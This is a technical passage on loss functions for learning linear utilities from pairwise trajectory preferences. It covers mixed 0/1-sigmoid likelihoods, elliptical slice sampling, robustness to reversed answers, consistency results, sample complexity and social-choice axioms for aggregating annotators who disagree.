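Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann chose the weights (n − 1)/n and 1/n so that the 0/1 part "always dominates". Satisfying another comparison would then be better than widening any margins. The cup data contradict this, as the following probabilities for m = 1 show.

| Comparison | p under A | p under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.924 each | 0.976 each |
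| 4 | 0.924 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.0095 | 0.090 |
| Product | 0.0069 | 0.0075 |

B has a higher likelihood than A even though it violates two comparisons and A violates only one. This is because of the fifth answer, where the indicator under A is zero and the sigmoid is only 0.047, so the answer contributes a factor of one fifth of that, or 0.0095. This factor approaches zero as the violation grows.

The claim is correct for the margins of satisfied comparisons. Satisfying one more of five comparisons multiplies its factor by at least 9, while widening the margins of the other four multiplies their product by at most (10/9)⁴, or about 1.52. For any n, the gain from wider margins stays below a factor of 1.65. But a learner can also gain by making a violation smaller, with no limit on the size of that gain.

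The negative logarithm shows both effects. For a satisfied comparison, the loss is approximately

(1 − σ(m·d))/n

which is the bounded sigmoid loss divided by n. For a violated comparison, it is exactly

log n + log(1 + exp(−m·d))

which is the logistic loss plus a fixed charge of log n. The mixture therefore keeps the logistic loss's long tail, the very feature that makes it sensitive to one large mistake.

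This also gives a condition under which the claim holds. At a tie, the logistic loss is log 2. Add up the amounts by which the logistic losses of the violated comparisons exceed log 2. If the sum is at most log n, the weights have a higher likelihood than any weights with more violations. Weights that satisfy every comparison always meet this condition, so on separable data they always beat weights that don't. With a single violation, the condition becomes

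m·|d| ≤ log(2n − 1)

For five comparisons the right-hand side is 2.2, and A's violation of 3 exceeds it. With eleven comparisons, a violation of 3 would be within the limit. A smaller m also helps A, which overtakes B on the five cup comparisons once m falls below about 0.97, but at m = 10, B is about 30 billion times as likely as A.

A designer who wants fewer violations to win every time could mix the losses instead of the likelihoods:

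ℓ(d) = ((n − 1)/n)·I(d ≤ 0) + (1/n)·(1 − σ(m·d))

A violated comparison now adds between 1 − 1/(2n) and 1 to the loss, and a satisfied one adds less than 1/(2n). The satisfied comparisons therefore add less than one half in total, which is too little to offset another violation if there are at least two comparisons. On the cup data with m = 1, this loss is 1.29 for A and 1.89 for B.

Even the mixed likelihood breaks the 0/1 loss's tie between the two regions. The vector (−0.8, 0.6), which rewards the arm for moving away from the shelf, violates only the fourth comparison. Its likelihood is 0.060, almost nine times that of A. Most of this advantage comes from its smaller violation, and very little from wider margins. On separable data, the likelihood varies by less than a factor of two among all the weights that satisfy every comparison, so the choice among them depends largely on the prior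 and on how the learner summarises the posterior.

### Drawing weights from a posterior with jumps

The product of the probabilities jumps whenever a change in θ turns a violated comparison into a satisfied one. Gradient methods use only the gentle slopes between the jumps, so Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann draw random weight vectors from the posterior instead. Their prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², which suits elliptical slice sampling, developed for normal priors by Murray, Adams and MacKay (2010) in *Elliptical slice sampling*.

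The sampler moves from one weight vector to the next so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. One move from the current θ takes four steps.

1. Draw a random vector ν from the prior. Together, θ and ν define an ellipse of candidates, θ′ = θ·cos α + ν·sin α.
2. Multiply the likelihood of θ by a random number between 0 and 1. The result is the threshold that the next vector has to exceed.
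3. Draw an angle α at random from the full circle and calculate the likelihood of θ′. If it exceeds the threshold, θ′ is the next vector.
4. Otherwise, shrink the range of angles so that it ends at the rejected angle but still contains α = 0, the current θ. Draw again from this range and repeat the test.

Suppose the sampler is at A on the cup data and draws ν = (0, 1). The ellipse is then a circle, and α is the angle from A. If the random number is 0.5, the threshold is half of 0.0069, or 0.0035. The first draw, 200°, gives a point that violates four comparisons and has a likelihood of 0.000009, so the sampler rejects it. The range then runs from −160° to 200°. The second draw, −60°, also fails and cuts the range to between −60° and 200°. The third, 120°, gives (−0.5, 0.87), whose likelihood of 0.068 is above the threshold, so the sampler accepts it. The sampler has moved from A's region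 to the opposite task in one step, skipping the less likely region around B.

The method needs no gradient and has no step size to tune, but the loop in step 4 must end. *Reversibility of elliptical slice sampling revisited* (Hasenpflug, Telezhnikov and Rudolf, 2023) proves that the loop ends, and that the sampler has the right long-run distribution, if the likelihood is positive and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity here means that if a weight vector's likelihood is above the threshold, so is the likelihood of every weight vector in a small neighbourhood around it.

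The mixed likelihood meets this condition because it counts ties as violations. Using I(d ≥ 0) instead would remove the guarantee. On the cup data, a sampler that started with all weights at zero would then count all five ties as satisfied, giving a likelihood of 0.59. Every other weight vector violates at least one comparison and has a likelihood below 0.1. At least 83% of the time, the threshold would exceed the likelihood of every other point on the ellipse, and in exact arithmetic the loop would then run forever. With I(d > 0), the zero vector has a likelihood of 0.00001, so the sampler leaves it easily.

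The number of samples needed is harder to determine. *Geometric convergence of elliptical slice sampling* (2021) proves that the sampler approaches its target at a geometric rate when the density relative to the prior is continuous, strictly positive and well behaved far from the origin. The jumps violate continuity, although the paper's numerical results indicate that its condition isn't necessary. The method is still in use, and *Multiproposal Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) presents it as a self-tuning option for normal priors.

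The designer still has to choose m and σ, but this is effectively one choice, because doubling σ has the same effect on the posterior over directions as doubling m.

### Four simulated tasks

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann tested the mixture inside a complete learning system. In each round, the system estimated the utility from the answers so far, improved its policy, recorded ten new trajectories and asked for one new preference. The first round had two preferences. Each new question compared the new trajectory that had the highest estimated utility with the best trajectory so far. The policy update limited how far the new action probabilities could move from the old ones, so the robot's behaviour stayed varied enough to produce useful comparisons. Unlike the method from Akrour's group, this system needed neither a model of the environment nor a large set of transitions recorded in advance.

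The experiment compared three ways of estimating the utility. The first was the linear program with the two-slope loss. The other two used the mixed likelihood, with 100,000 samples to let the sampler settle and another 100,000 to describe the posterior. One took the most likely posterior sample as its estimate, and the other took the mean. The gridworld experiment also included a comparison with the results of Akrour's group, which used the integrated piecewise likelihood. Each task had 20 trials, except the acrobot, which had 10.

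| Task | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 25 features | 25 | Linear program ahead of both sampled versions; the new system ahead of Akrour's |
| Bicycle, 400 basis functions | 25 | Linear program and posterior mean nearly equal, both ahead of the most likely sample |
| Pendulum swing-up, 700 features | 40 | Linear program fastest to a plateau near −1900; most likely sample quickest to converge after that; posterior mean behind |
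| Acrobot, 300 features | 15 | Linear program only: median −211.3, against −385.2 for the earlier method EPMC |

The gridworld was an easy control problem, but its fields had similar rewards, which made the true reward hard to reconstruct. On the bicycle, the paper concludes that the posterior mean did better than the linear program, but describes the two as nearly on par when discussing the results. The acrobot was difficult because a random policy rarely reaches the goal within 500 steps, so most early trajectories would have been equally bad. The researchers made sure that every run had at least one preference within the first three rounds.

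Sampling took 80 to 90 seconds on the gridworld and 100 to 150 seconds on the larger tasks, while each linear program took a fraction of a second. The Gaussian processes that represented the policies used most of the computing time, so this difference matters less than it seems.

The results suggest that the simple linear program was good enough for these tasks, even though the researchers tuned m and σ by hand on the same tasks, which should have helped the sampled versions. But the experiment can't be used to rank the losses. The linear program and the mixture also differed in how they constrained the weights, and the sampler may have approximated a 700-dimensional posterior poorly. Each version also trained its own policy, so the trajectories and questions differed between versions. No version used a hinge loss or a plain logistic loss.

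The answers came from a program that compared the true total rewards without error. The experiment therefore hardly tested how the losses treat contradictory answers, which is where they differ most. There may still have been some contradictions. The paper's formula for the trajectory features includes a discount factor, set to 0.98 in the experiments, but the simulated expert didn't discount. If the features did use that factor, the last of 60 steps in the swing-up task would count only about 30% as much as the first, and a correct answer could look like a mistake.

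Contradictory answers would be a particular problem for the posterior mean. If two weight vectors satisfy every comparison, so does their average. On the cup data, however, A and (−0.8, 0.6) each violate one comparison, and their average, (0.1, 0.3), violates two. A posterior split evenly between these two vectors would therefore have a mean that fits the answers worse than either vector. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann left the analysis of noisy preferences to future work.

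### Later experiments that change only the loss

Later work on trajectory preferences has focused more on the whole learning system than on the loss. For example, *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considered a range of utility models and chose Bayesian linear regression because it performed well and allowed a theoretical analysis. Cleaner comparisons of losses come from research on neural networks, especially language models.

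In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of image network with five losses. Each training example was a pair of handwritten digits, and the preferred image was usually the one with the larger digit. They generated 10,000 training pairs from the Bradley-Terry model, then reversed between 0% and 40% of the answers at random. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which the network recognised the larger digit, averaged over five runs.

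| Answers reversed | Logistic | Hinge | Plain linear | Ramp | Bounded sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at d = −1 to 0 at d = 1 and is flat on both sides. The ramp loss and the bounded sigmoid were clearly the best when many answers were wrong. They were also slightly ahead when no answers were reversed, perhaps because the Bradley-Terry model had already produced some wrong answers. For example, if the reward is the digit, the model ranks a 3 above a 4 in 27% of cases.

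The hinge and logistic losses never differed in accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. This fits the cup data, where both lead to weights that reward moving away from the shelf. As the noise increased, accuracy fell least with the plain linear loss, but it started so much lower that it exceeded the logistic loss's accuracy only at 20% noise.

These gaps would probably be smaller with a linear utility. An image network trained for a hundred passes through the data can memorise many individual wrong answers, and the logistic and hinge losses keep pushing it to do so. A utility with only four weights can't do this across thousands of comparisons. Every pair in the experiment was also equally likely to be reversed, whereas people err more often on close pairs, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge.

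In their second experiment, Nishimori and colleagues included a newer loss similar to the 2016 mixture. The loss comes from ROPO, a method for training language models on noisy preferences, and adds a weighted logistic loss to a weighted bounded sigmoid loss. They used it without the rest of ROPO. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public data sets, and used another language model to judge how often its responses were better than reference responses.

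| Loss | Anthropic HH, 0% reversed | Anthropic HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO mixture | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Bounded sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The mixture beat the logistic loss in all four columns. It was clearly worse than the bounded sigmoid alone only on UltraFeedback with 40% of the answers reversed, and was within one percentage point of it in the other three columns.

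These gaps are much smaller than those for the digits, and they may not come only from how each loss treats mistakes. The experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model itself instead of a separate utility. The "utility" of a response then measures how much more likely the model is to produce it than before training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the loss therefore also affects how far the model moves from its starting point. For example, a hinge loss has zero gradient once a comparison passes the margin, while a logistic loss still has some. With a linear utility, the norm penalty or bound on θ controls this separately from the loss.

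When the data are carefully selected, the choice of loss seems to matter less. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the same 27-billion-parameter network with eight losses on about 80,000 comparisons of language-model responses. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better response higher, the logistic loss averaged 93.8 and the hinge loss 93.3. The logistic loss with a changed temperature averaged 93.7, and a squared error that pulled every difference towards a fixed margin averaged 92.3.

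Only one loss did much worse, scoring 87.6. It classified each response as good or bad on its own instead of using the difference between two scores. It had the best result of the eight losses on safety questions, 94.0, but scored only 74.9 on ordinary chat, where the logistic loss scored 95.8. This may be because an answer to a safety question is often acceptable or unacceptable in itself, while the better of two chat responses may be only slightly better than the other.

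Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is the best overall, but it beat the hinge loss by only half a point. They later found that some of their training prompts might overlap with the test and removed about 5,000 of them. Retraining with the same logistic loss raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3, as much as the gap between the two losses.

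## Wrong answers, wrong noise models and statistical guarantees

A comparison's pull on the weights is the negative of the loss's slope at the comparison's utility difference d. The table gives this pull at four values of d, with m = 1 for the sigmoid forms, √2·σp = 1 for the cumulative normal, M = 4 for the integrated piecewise likelihood and n = 5 for the mixture.

| Loss | d = 2 | d = −0.2 | d = −3 | d = −6 |
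|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-slope | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 2.4 | 8 | 14 |
| Logistic | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.06 | 0.93 | 3.28 | 6.16 |
| Integrated piecewise | 0.09 | 0.94 | 2.10 | answer impossible |
| 0/1-sigmoid mixture | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Bounded sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

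For large violations, the pull levels off under the hinge and logistic losses, keeps growing under the cumulative normal, and almost disappears under the bounded sigmoid. Under the integrated piecewise likelihood, it grows without limit as the violation approaches M.

One wrong answer can reverse the sign of a weight even when the loss limits each answer's pull. Suppose progress is the only feature, and the person gives one wrong answer with a difference of −3 and several correct ones with a difference of 0.5 each. At a weight of zero, every d is zero, so the loss has the same slope for every answer. If the loss is convex and smooth at that point, the best weight has the same sign as the sum of the differences. Six correct answers cancel the wrong one, and a seventh makes the weight positive. This holds for the hinge, logistic and cumulative normal losses. Their different tails affect the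 size of the weight, and also the direction of the weight vector when there are several features.

The bounded sigmoid needs only two correct answers, because the total loss is then about 1 for a large positive weight and about 2 for a large negative one. But gradient descent from zero still starts in the wrong direction, for the same reason as before, and gets stuck at a weight of about −0.8, so a designer who uses this loss should try several starting points.

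### Random mistakes and the symmetry condition

Suppose an accident, such as a slip of the finger, reverses each answer with the same probability ε, which is below one half. A comparison whose correct answer has utility difference d then has an average loss of

(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + ε[ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d)]

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is the same constant for every d. With such a loss, mistakes multiply the average loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so the weights that minimize it are the same as they would be without mistakes.

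The bounded sigmoid meets this condition because its values at d and −d add up to 1. The plain linear loss also meets it, with a sum of 0, and so does the 0/1 loss except at exact ties. For the hinge loss, the sum rises from 2 at d = 0 to 4 at d = 3, and for the logistic loss with m = 1, it rises from 1.39 to 3.10 over the same range. With these two losses, random mistakes act as an extra penalty on large utility differences, even where the weights rank the pair correctly.

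This penalty can change the ranking. Suppose longer recordings of the cup-carrying arm give four difference vectors: (25, 0), (1, 5), and (1, −1) twice. Candidate A satisfies all four. If the person answers each question many times and 10% of the answers are reversed, the best logistic weights are about (0.11, 0.18), which violate the last two comparisons. The hinge loss gives (0.04, 0.19), which violates the same two. Both losses keep the weight on progress small because a reversed answer to the first question would otherwise add a very large loss. Satisfying (1, 5) then depends mostly on the second feature. With the length of θ limited to 1, the bounded sigmoid gives (0.98, 0.20) and the plain linear loss gives (0.99, 0.11). Both satisfy all four comparisons, and each remains the best choice under its loss for any ε below one half.

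Only a linear loss is both symmetric and convex, because symmetry makes the curve bend downward at −d wherever it bends upward at d. A designer who wants protection against random mistakes must therefore accept either local minima or the linear loss, which lets easy answers outweigh violated ones even when every answer is correct.

In 2025, Nishimori and colleagues applied the symmetry condition to preferences and proved that if one reward function has a higher average symmetric loss than another on noisy answers, it also has a higher average loss on clean ones. The equation above holds for each pair and any utility function, so the result also applies to linear utilities. But the result concerns averages over unlimited data. In a small sample, several mistakes may by chance point in the same direction.

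They also consider one-sided mistakes. In their example, the first item is better in 80% of pairs, and the annotator always answers these correctly. When the second item is better, half of the answers are wrong. Randomly swapping the order of the items, along with the answers, doesn't change the total loss, and they treat the swapped data as having an overall error rate of 10%.

This is safe if the two groups of pairs are otherwise alike. If not, the mistakes change how much each group counts. In this example, a symmetric loss learns only from the first group, because the answers in the second are uniformly random. If the person is biased towards a position on the screen, a designer can make the groups alike by showing the trajectories in random order. Random order doesn't help if the bias is towards a source, such as when an annotator favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of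 quality.

### When the noise model is wrong

A likelihood uses the frequency of mistakes to estimate how much each feature matters, so a wrong noise model can distort the estimated trade-offs between features. Suppose the person's true weights are (4, 1) and the robot asks two questions many times each, with difference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The person answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and otherwise follows the sigmoid. They choose the better trajectory 93.4% of the time on the first question and 70.8% of the time on the second.

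Fitting the plain sigmoid to these frequencies gives weights of (2.65, 0.89), which make the first feature about three times as important as the second, when the true ratio is four. This error can reverse the predicted preference in new comparisons. For a pair with the difference vector (1, −3.5), the true utility difference is 0.5, but the learned one is −0.45. More answers to the same two questions would not correct the error, although questions that trade one feature off against the other could reveal it.

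The wrong noise model can also exaggerate the ratio of the weights. If the person's errors are normally distributed and the true weights are (2, 0.5), with √2·σp = 1, the logistic fit gives a ratio of 4.7 instead of 4. Normal errors make mistakes on easy questions very rare, and the logistic model can fit this only with a stronger preference.

The average hinge loss is lowest at d = 1 for any question that the person answers correctly more than half the time, regardless of the exact frequency. The learned weights are therefore (1, 1) in both of these cases, as if the features mattered equally. The bounded sigmoid pushes both differences towards infinity and leaves their ratio undetermined. Nishimori and colleagues point out that no symmetric loss can recover the probabilities behind the answers, or therefore the exact size of the rewards, while the logistic and squared losses can. The designer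 has to decide whether to rely on the error rates, which are informative if the noise model is roughly right but misleading if most mistakes are accidents.

### Whether a low loss means a correct ranking

A surrogate loss should at least be statistically consistent, meaning that with unlimited data, a learner that minimises it also minimises the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. Much of the theory concerns bipartite ranking, where each item is either good or bad and the aim is to rank good items above bad ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

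Gao and Zhou (2012) prove in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that the pairwise logistic and exponential losses are consistent with AUC. They also derive consistent variants of the hinge loss, including the hinge raised to a power greater than 1, such as the squared hinge. Uematsu and Lee proved in 2017 that the ordinary hinge loss is not consistent in this setting, according to *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023).

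A similar failure can occur with direct comparisons of just three trajectories. Suppose people prefer a to b 55% of the time, b to c 65% of the time, and a to c 69% of the time, as a Bradley-Terry model would predict, and the learner can assign any utility to each trajectory. The hinge loss for each pair alone is lowest at a utility difference of 1, but all three differences cannot be 1 because the difference between a and c is the sum of the other two. The average loss is lowest when a and b have equal utility and c is one unit lower. The learner therefore fails to learn the weakest preference, and no amount of data would make it rank a above b. The logistic loss gives differences of 0.20, 0.62 and 0.82, which add up correctly and reproduce all three frequencies.

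This example also limits a theorem by Nishimori and colleagues about classification-calibrated losses, which pick the more likely answer when minimised for one pair alone. They argue that any such loss leads to a correctly ordered reward if the more likely answer always agrees with the true reward and every pair can occur. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, yet it produces the tie between a and b. Their proof relies on a result about classifiers that can score each pair freely, whereas the utility differences between x and y and between y and z must sum to the difference between x and z. The bounded sigmoid avoids the problem if the length of θ is unlimited, because the learner can scale up correctly ordered utilities until the expected loss on every pair is close to its minimum. Gao and Zhou likewise find that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for AUC consistency.

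Consistency proofs usually allow the learner to choose any function. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) contrasts this with guarantees for a specific set of functions H, such as linear utilities. The two guarantees agree if the best function in H does as well as the best function of any kind. Otherwise, a proof for unrestricted functions may not apply to H.

The four difference vectors from the arm's longer recordings show why. With 10% of the answers reversed, the logistic loss is lowest when every d is log 9, or about 2.2. A learner that could score each pair separately would choose this value and rank every pair correctly. A linear utility has only two weights, so it cannot set all three distinct differences to log 9. The weights that minimize its logistic loss produce two violations, although other weights produce none.

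In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a more general negative result, with neural networks in mind. It applies when the functions can rank any given pair correctly but separate some pairs only by an arbitrarily small amount. Linear utilities with a norm of at most 1 meet this condition if trajectories can be almost identical, because d cannot exceed the length of the difference vector.

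The proof uses a single pair. Suppose its difference vector has length 0.01 and the person always prefers the same trajectory. With m = 1, the best weights have a logistic loss of 0.688 and zero weights have almost the same loss, 0.693, but only the best weights rank the pair correctly. As the difference vector gets shorter, the gap in loss approaches zero while the gap in ranking stays the same. The surrogate loss alone therefore cannot give a useful bound on ranking errors that holds for every distribution of pairs.

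This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that fits usually fail. Mohri and Zhong recommend a margin that grows with how different the two responses are, so that the learner isn't forced to separate near-synonyms. For trajectories, a designer can often avoid the problem by not asking about near-duplicates. Mohri and Zhong's analysis also favours losses with steeper tails, such as a cubed hinge, over the logistic loss when a model has limited capacity. However, steeper tails make the learner more vulnerable to wrong answers, because they give one large mistake more influence.

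### How many answers a linear utility needs

Guarantees for a finite number of answers depend on whether the designer wants to predict the person's preferences or recover the weights. The best-known guarantee concerns the weights and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved it in 2023, and Ge and colleagues restate it in their paper on comparison queries. For k features and n answers, the logistic estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

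√((1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)²) ≤ C·√((k + log(1/δ))/n)

where C is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the utility difference over the questions the person answered. Four times as many answers halve the bound.

The weights can be inaccurate even when the error in these differences is small. If the robot asks only the first cup question, with x = (0.5, 2), adding any multiple of (4, −1) to θ leaves d unchanged. To rule this out, the difference vectors must vary in every direction. Let λ be the smallest average value of (v·xᵢ)² over all vectors v of length 1. The error in the weights is then at most 1/√λ times the error in the differences. For the first cup question alone, λ is zero. For the first four comparisons it is 0.07, which gives a factor of 3.75, and for all five it is 1.48, which gives a factor of 0.82. The long fifth vector therefore improves the guarantee the most, but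 a wrong answer to the fifth comparison also does the most harm.

Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other noise models whose negative log-likelihood has curvature of at least some positive constant. They assume features between 0 and 1 and non-negative weights that sum to 1, so d always lies between −1 and 1. Both the logistic and the cumulative normal losses meet the curvature condition over this range. The integrated piecewise likelihood does not, because its loss is not convex.

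Without a noise model, the weights may be impossible to recover even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose one trajectory in every pair is better on every feature, as in the first cup comparison. Any non-negative weights then predict the same answers, so the learner can't tell whether the person cares mainly about progress or about a level cup.

Noise can help here by letting the learner tell apart people with different weights, but only if the learner assumes the right noise curve. Under the sigmoid with m = 1, a person with weights (0.2, 0.8) would choose the better trajectory in the first comparison 85% of the time, and one with weights (0.8, 0.2) only 69% of the time.

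Predicting preferences is easier without noise. Ge and colleagues show that, for any distribution of pairs, on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε noiseless answers suffice for an error rate of at most ε on new pairs. With noise, they prove that no learner can be similarly efficient for every distribution if the noise curve is continuous at d = 0, as the sigmoid and cumulative normal are. The hard pairs are so close in utility that the answers are almost coin tosses. Ge and colleagues judge each prediction against the person's true utility rather than the next noisy answer, so ranking a nearly tied pair wrongly still counts as a full mistake.

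An efficient guarantee is possible again if the feature vectors follow a well-behaved distribution. The density of this distribution must be bounded above, not be too low near the centre, and fall off exponentially further out. Near ties are then rare enough for the guarantee to hold, and it covers both the Bradley-Terry and the normal model. The feature vectors may not meet these conditions if a designer records many almost identical trajectories.

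A learner that chooses its own questions can recover the weights more easily. Without noise, the algorithm by Ge and colleagues repeatedly halves the range of possible weights in each dimension. It needs on the order of k·log(√k/ε) questions for k features and a maximum error of ε in the weights. With four features and ε = 0.1, about 12 questions would be enough if each cut the range exactly in half.

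When answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ is the probability of a correct answer at a utility difference of ε/√(k − 1). In the same example, with a sigmoid and m = 1, p₀ is only 0.514, so this factor is about 4,800. No person would answer so many repeated questions. The proof also assumes independent errors, which fails if a person misjudges a pair the same way every time. Finally, the algorithm requires a pair of trajectories for almost any difference vector it chooses, and a real robot may be unable to produce them.

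### Comparisons from people who disagree

Answers may contradict each other because of mistakes, as discussed so far, or because they come from several people who want different things. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the second case with ideas from social choice theory, which analyses voting rules. In its model, each person has their own linear utility and ranks all the items without error, and the learner has to combine the rankings into one linear utility.

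Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one item to another, so does the learned utility. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear utility agrees with the majority on every pair, the learner produces that utility's ranking. Fitting a linear utility can provably violate both requirements for a broad class of losses. This class contains every non-negative loss that somewhere falls below its value at d = 0 and is either strictly convex, or convex and never increasing in d. It includes the hinge, logistic and cumulative normal losses.

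For example, suppose three people compare every pair of four trajectories with features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−0.002, 0.003). Two of them have weights (1, 1) and rank the trajectories a, b, c′, c. The third has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them c′, c, b, a. All three prefer c′ to c, but the logistic fit to their 18 answers (six each) gives weights of about (0.35, 0.18), which rank c above c′.

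The learner reverses the only unanimous preference because that preference's difference vector is so short that it hardly affects the loss. The disputed comparisons have much longer vectors and determine the direction of θ. They also keep θ short, since a longer θ would increase the loss on the outvoted answers. The original proof uses six items, and its printed coordinates contain a small error. With weights (1, 1), the majority would prefer c to c′. Giving the majority a larger weight on the second feature repairs the proof.

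The 0/1 loss, which counts violated answers, is not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Minimising it satisfies majority consistency but can still reverse a unanimous preference. In the paper's example, six people rank 20 items, and no linear utility can respect the majority in all seven groups of items. One group is a single pair on which all six agree, so reversing it adds 6 violations. Each of the other groups contains three pairs on which people split five to one, so reversing the group adds a net 12 violations. The loss is therefore lowest when the learned utility reverses the unanimous pair.

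Another option is to replace every answer about a pair with the majority answer before fitting. Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that almost any decreasing loss then satisfies majority consistency. But no linear rule that uses only majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality, because it cannot distinguish a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

They therefore propose a voting rule that meets both requirements without minimising a loss. The rule scores each item by how many others it beats in majority votes. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring remaining item that could come next under a linear utility that respects every unanimous preference. Solving a series of linear programs gives the ranking in polynomial time. However, the rule requires the majority preference for each pair, and many preference data sets contain only one answer per pair. It can also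 produce the same ranking for two groups of people separately but a different one when the groups are combined.

Pareto optimality can fail partly because the utility function is linear. Earlier work had shown that a Bradley-Terry fit preserves unanimous preferences if each item can have any reward. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. In both cases, three voters and two features are enough to produce a failure.

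They also show that limiting the length of θ can cause the same failure even with a single, perfectly consistent person. For example, a person with weights (0.5, 1) prefers trajectory a = (1, 0) to c = (−0.1, 0.1), and c to b = (0, 0). If θ must have length 1, as in some robotics papers, the weights that minimize the logistic loss are about (0.998, 0.055), which rank b above c. The two comparisons involving a have much longer difference vectors, so satisfying them by a wide margin reduces the loss more than ranking b and c correctly.

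Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data instead of the loss. They prove that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference if the difference vectors cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths. The loss must be convex, smooth, bounded below and decreasing at d = 0, and at least two people must have different preferences. Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. A designer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its norm, but covering all directions uniformly may require reweighting the answers or collecting more. The proof assumes a continuous range of comparisons, and they leave open how many answers would approximate that range well enough.

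Majority consistency can still fail under these ideal conditions, although Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is always desirable. If 51% of people have one weight vector and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the learner to follow the first group completely. A shift of two percentage points would make it follow the second. In many applications, a compromise may be better.
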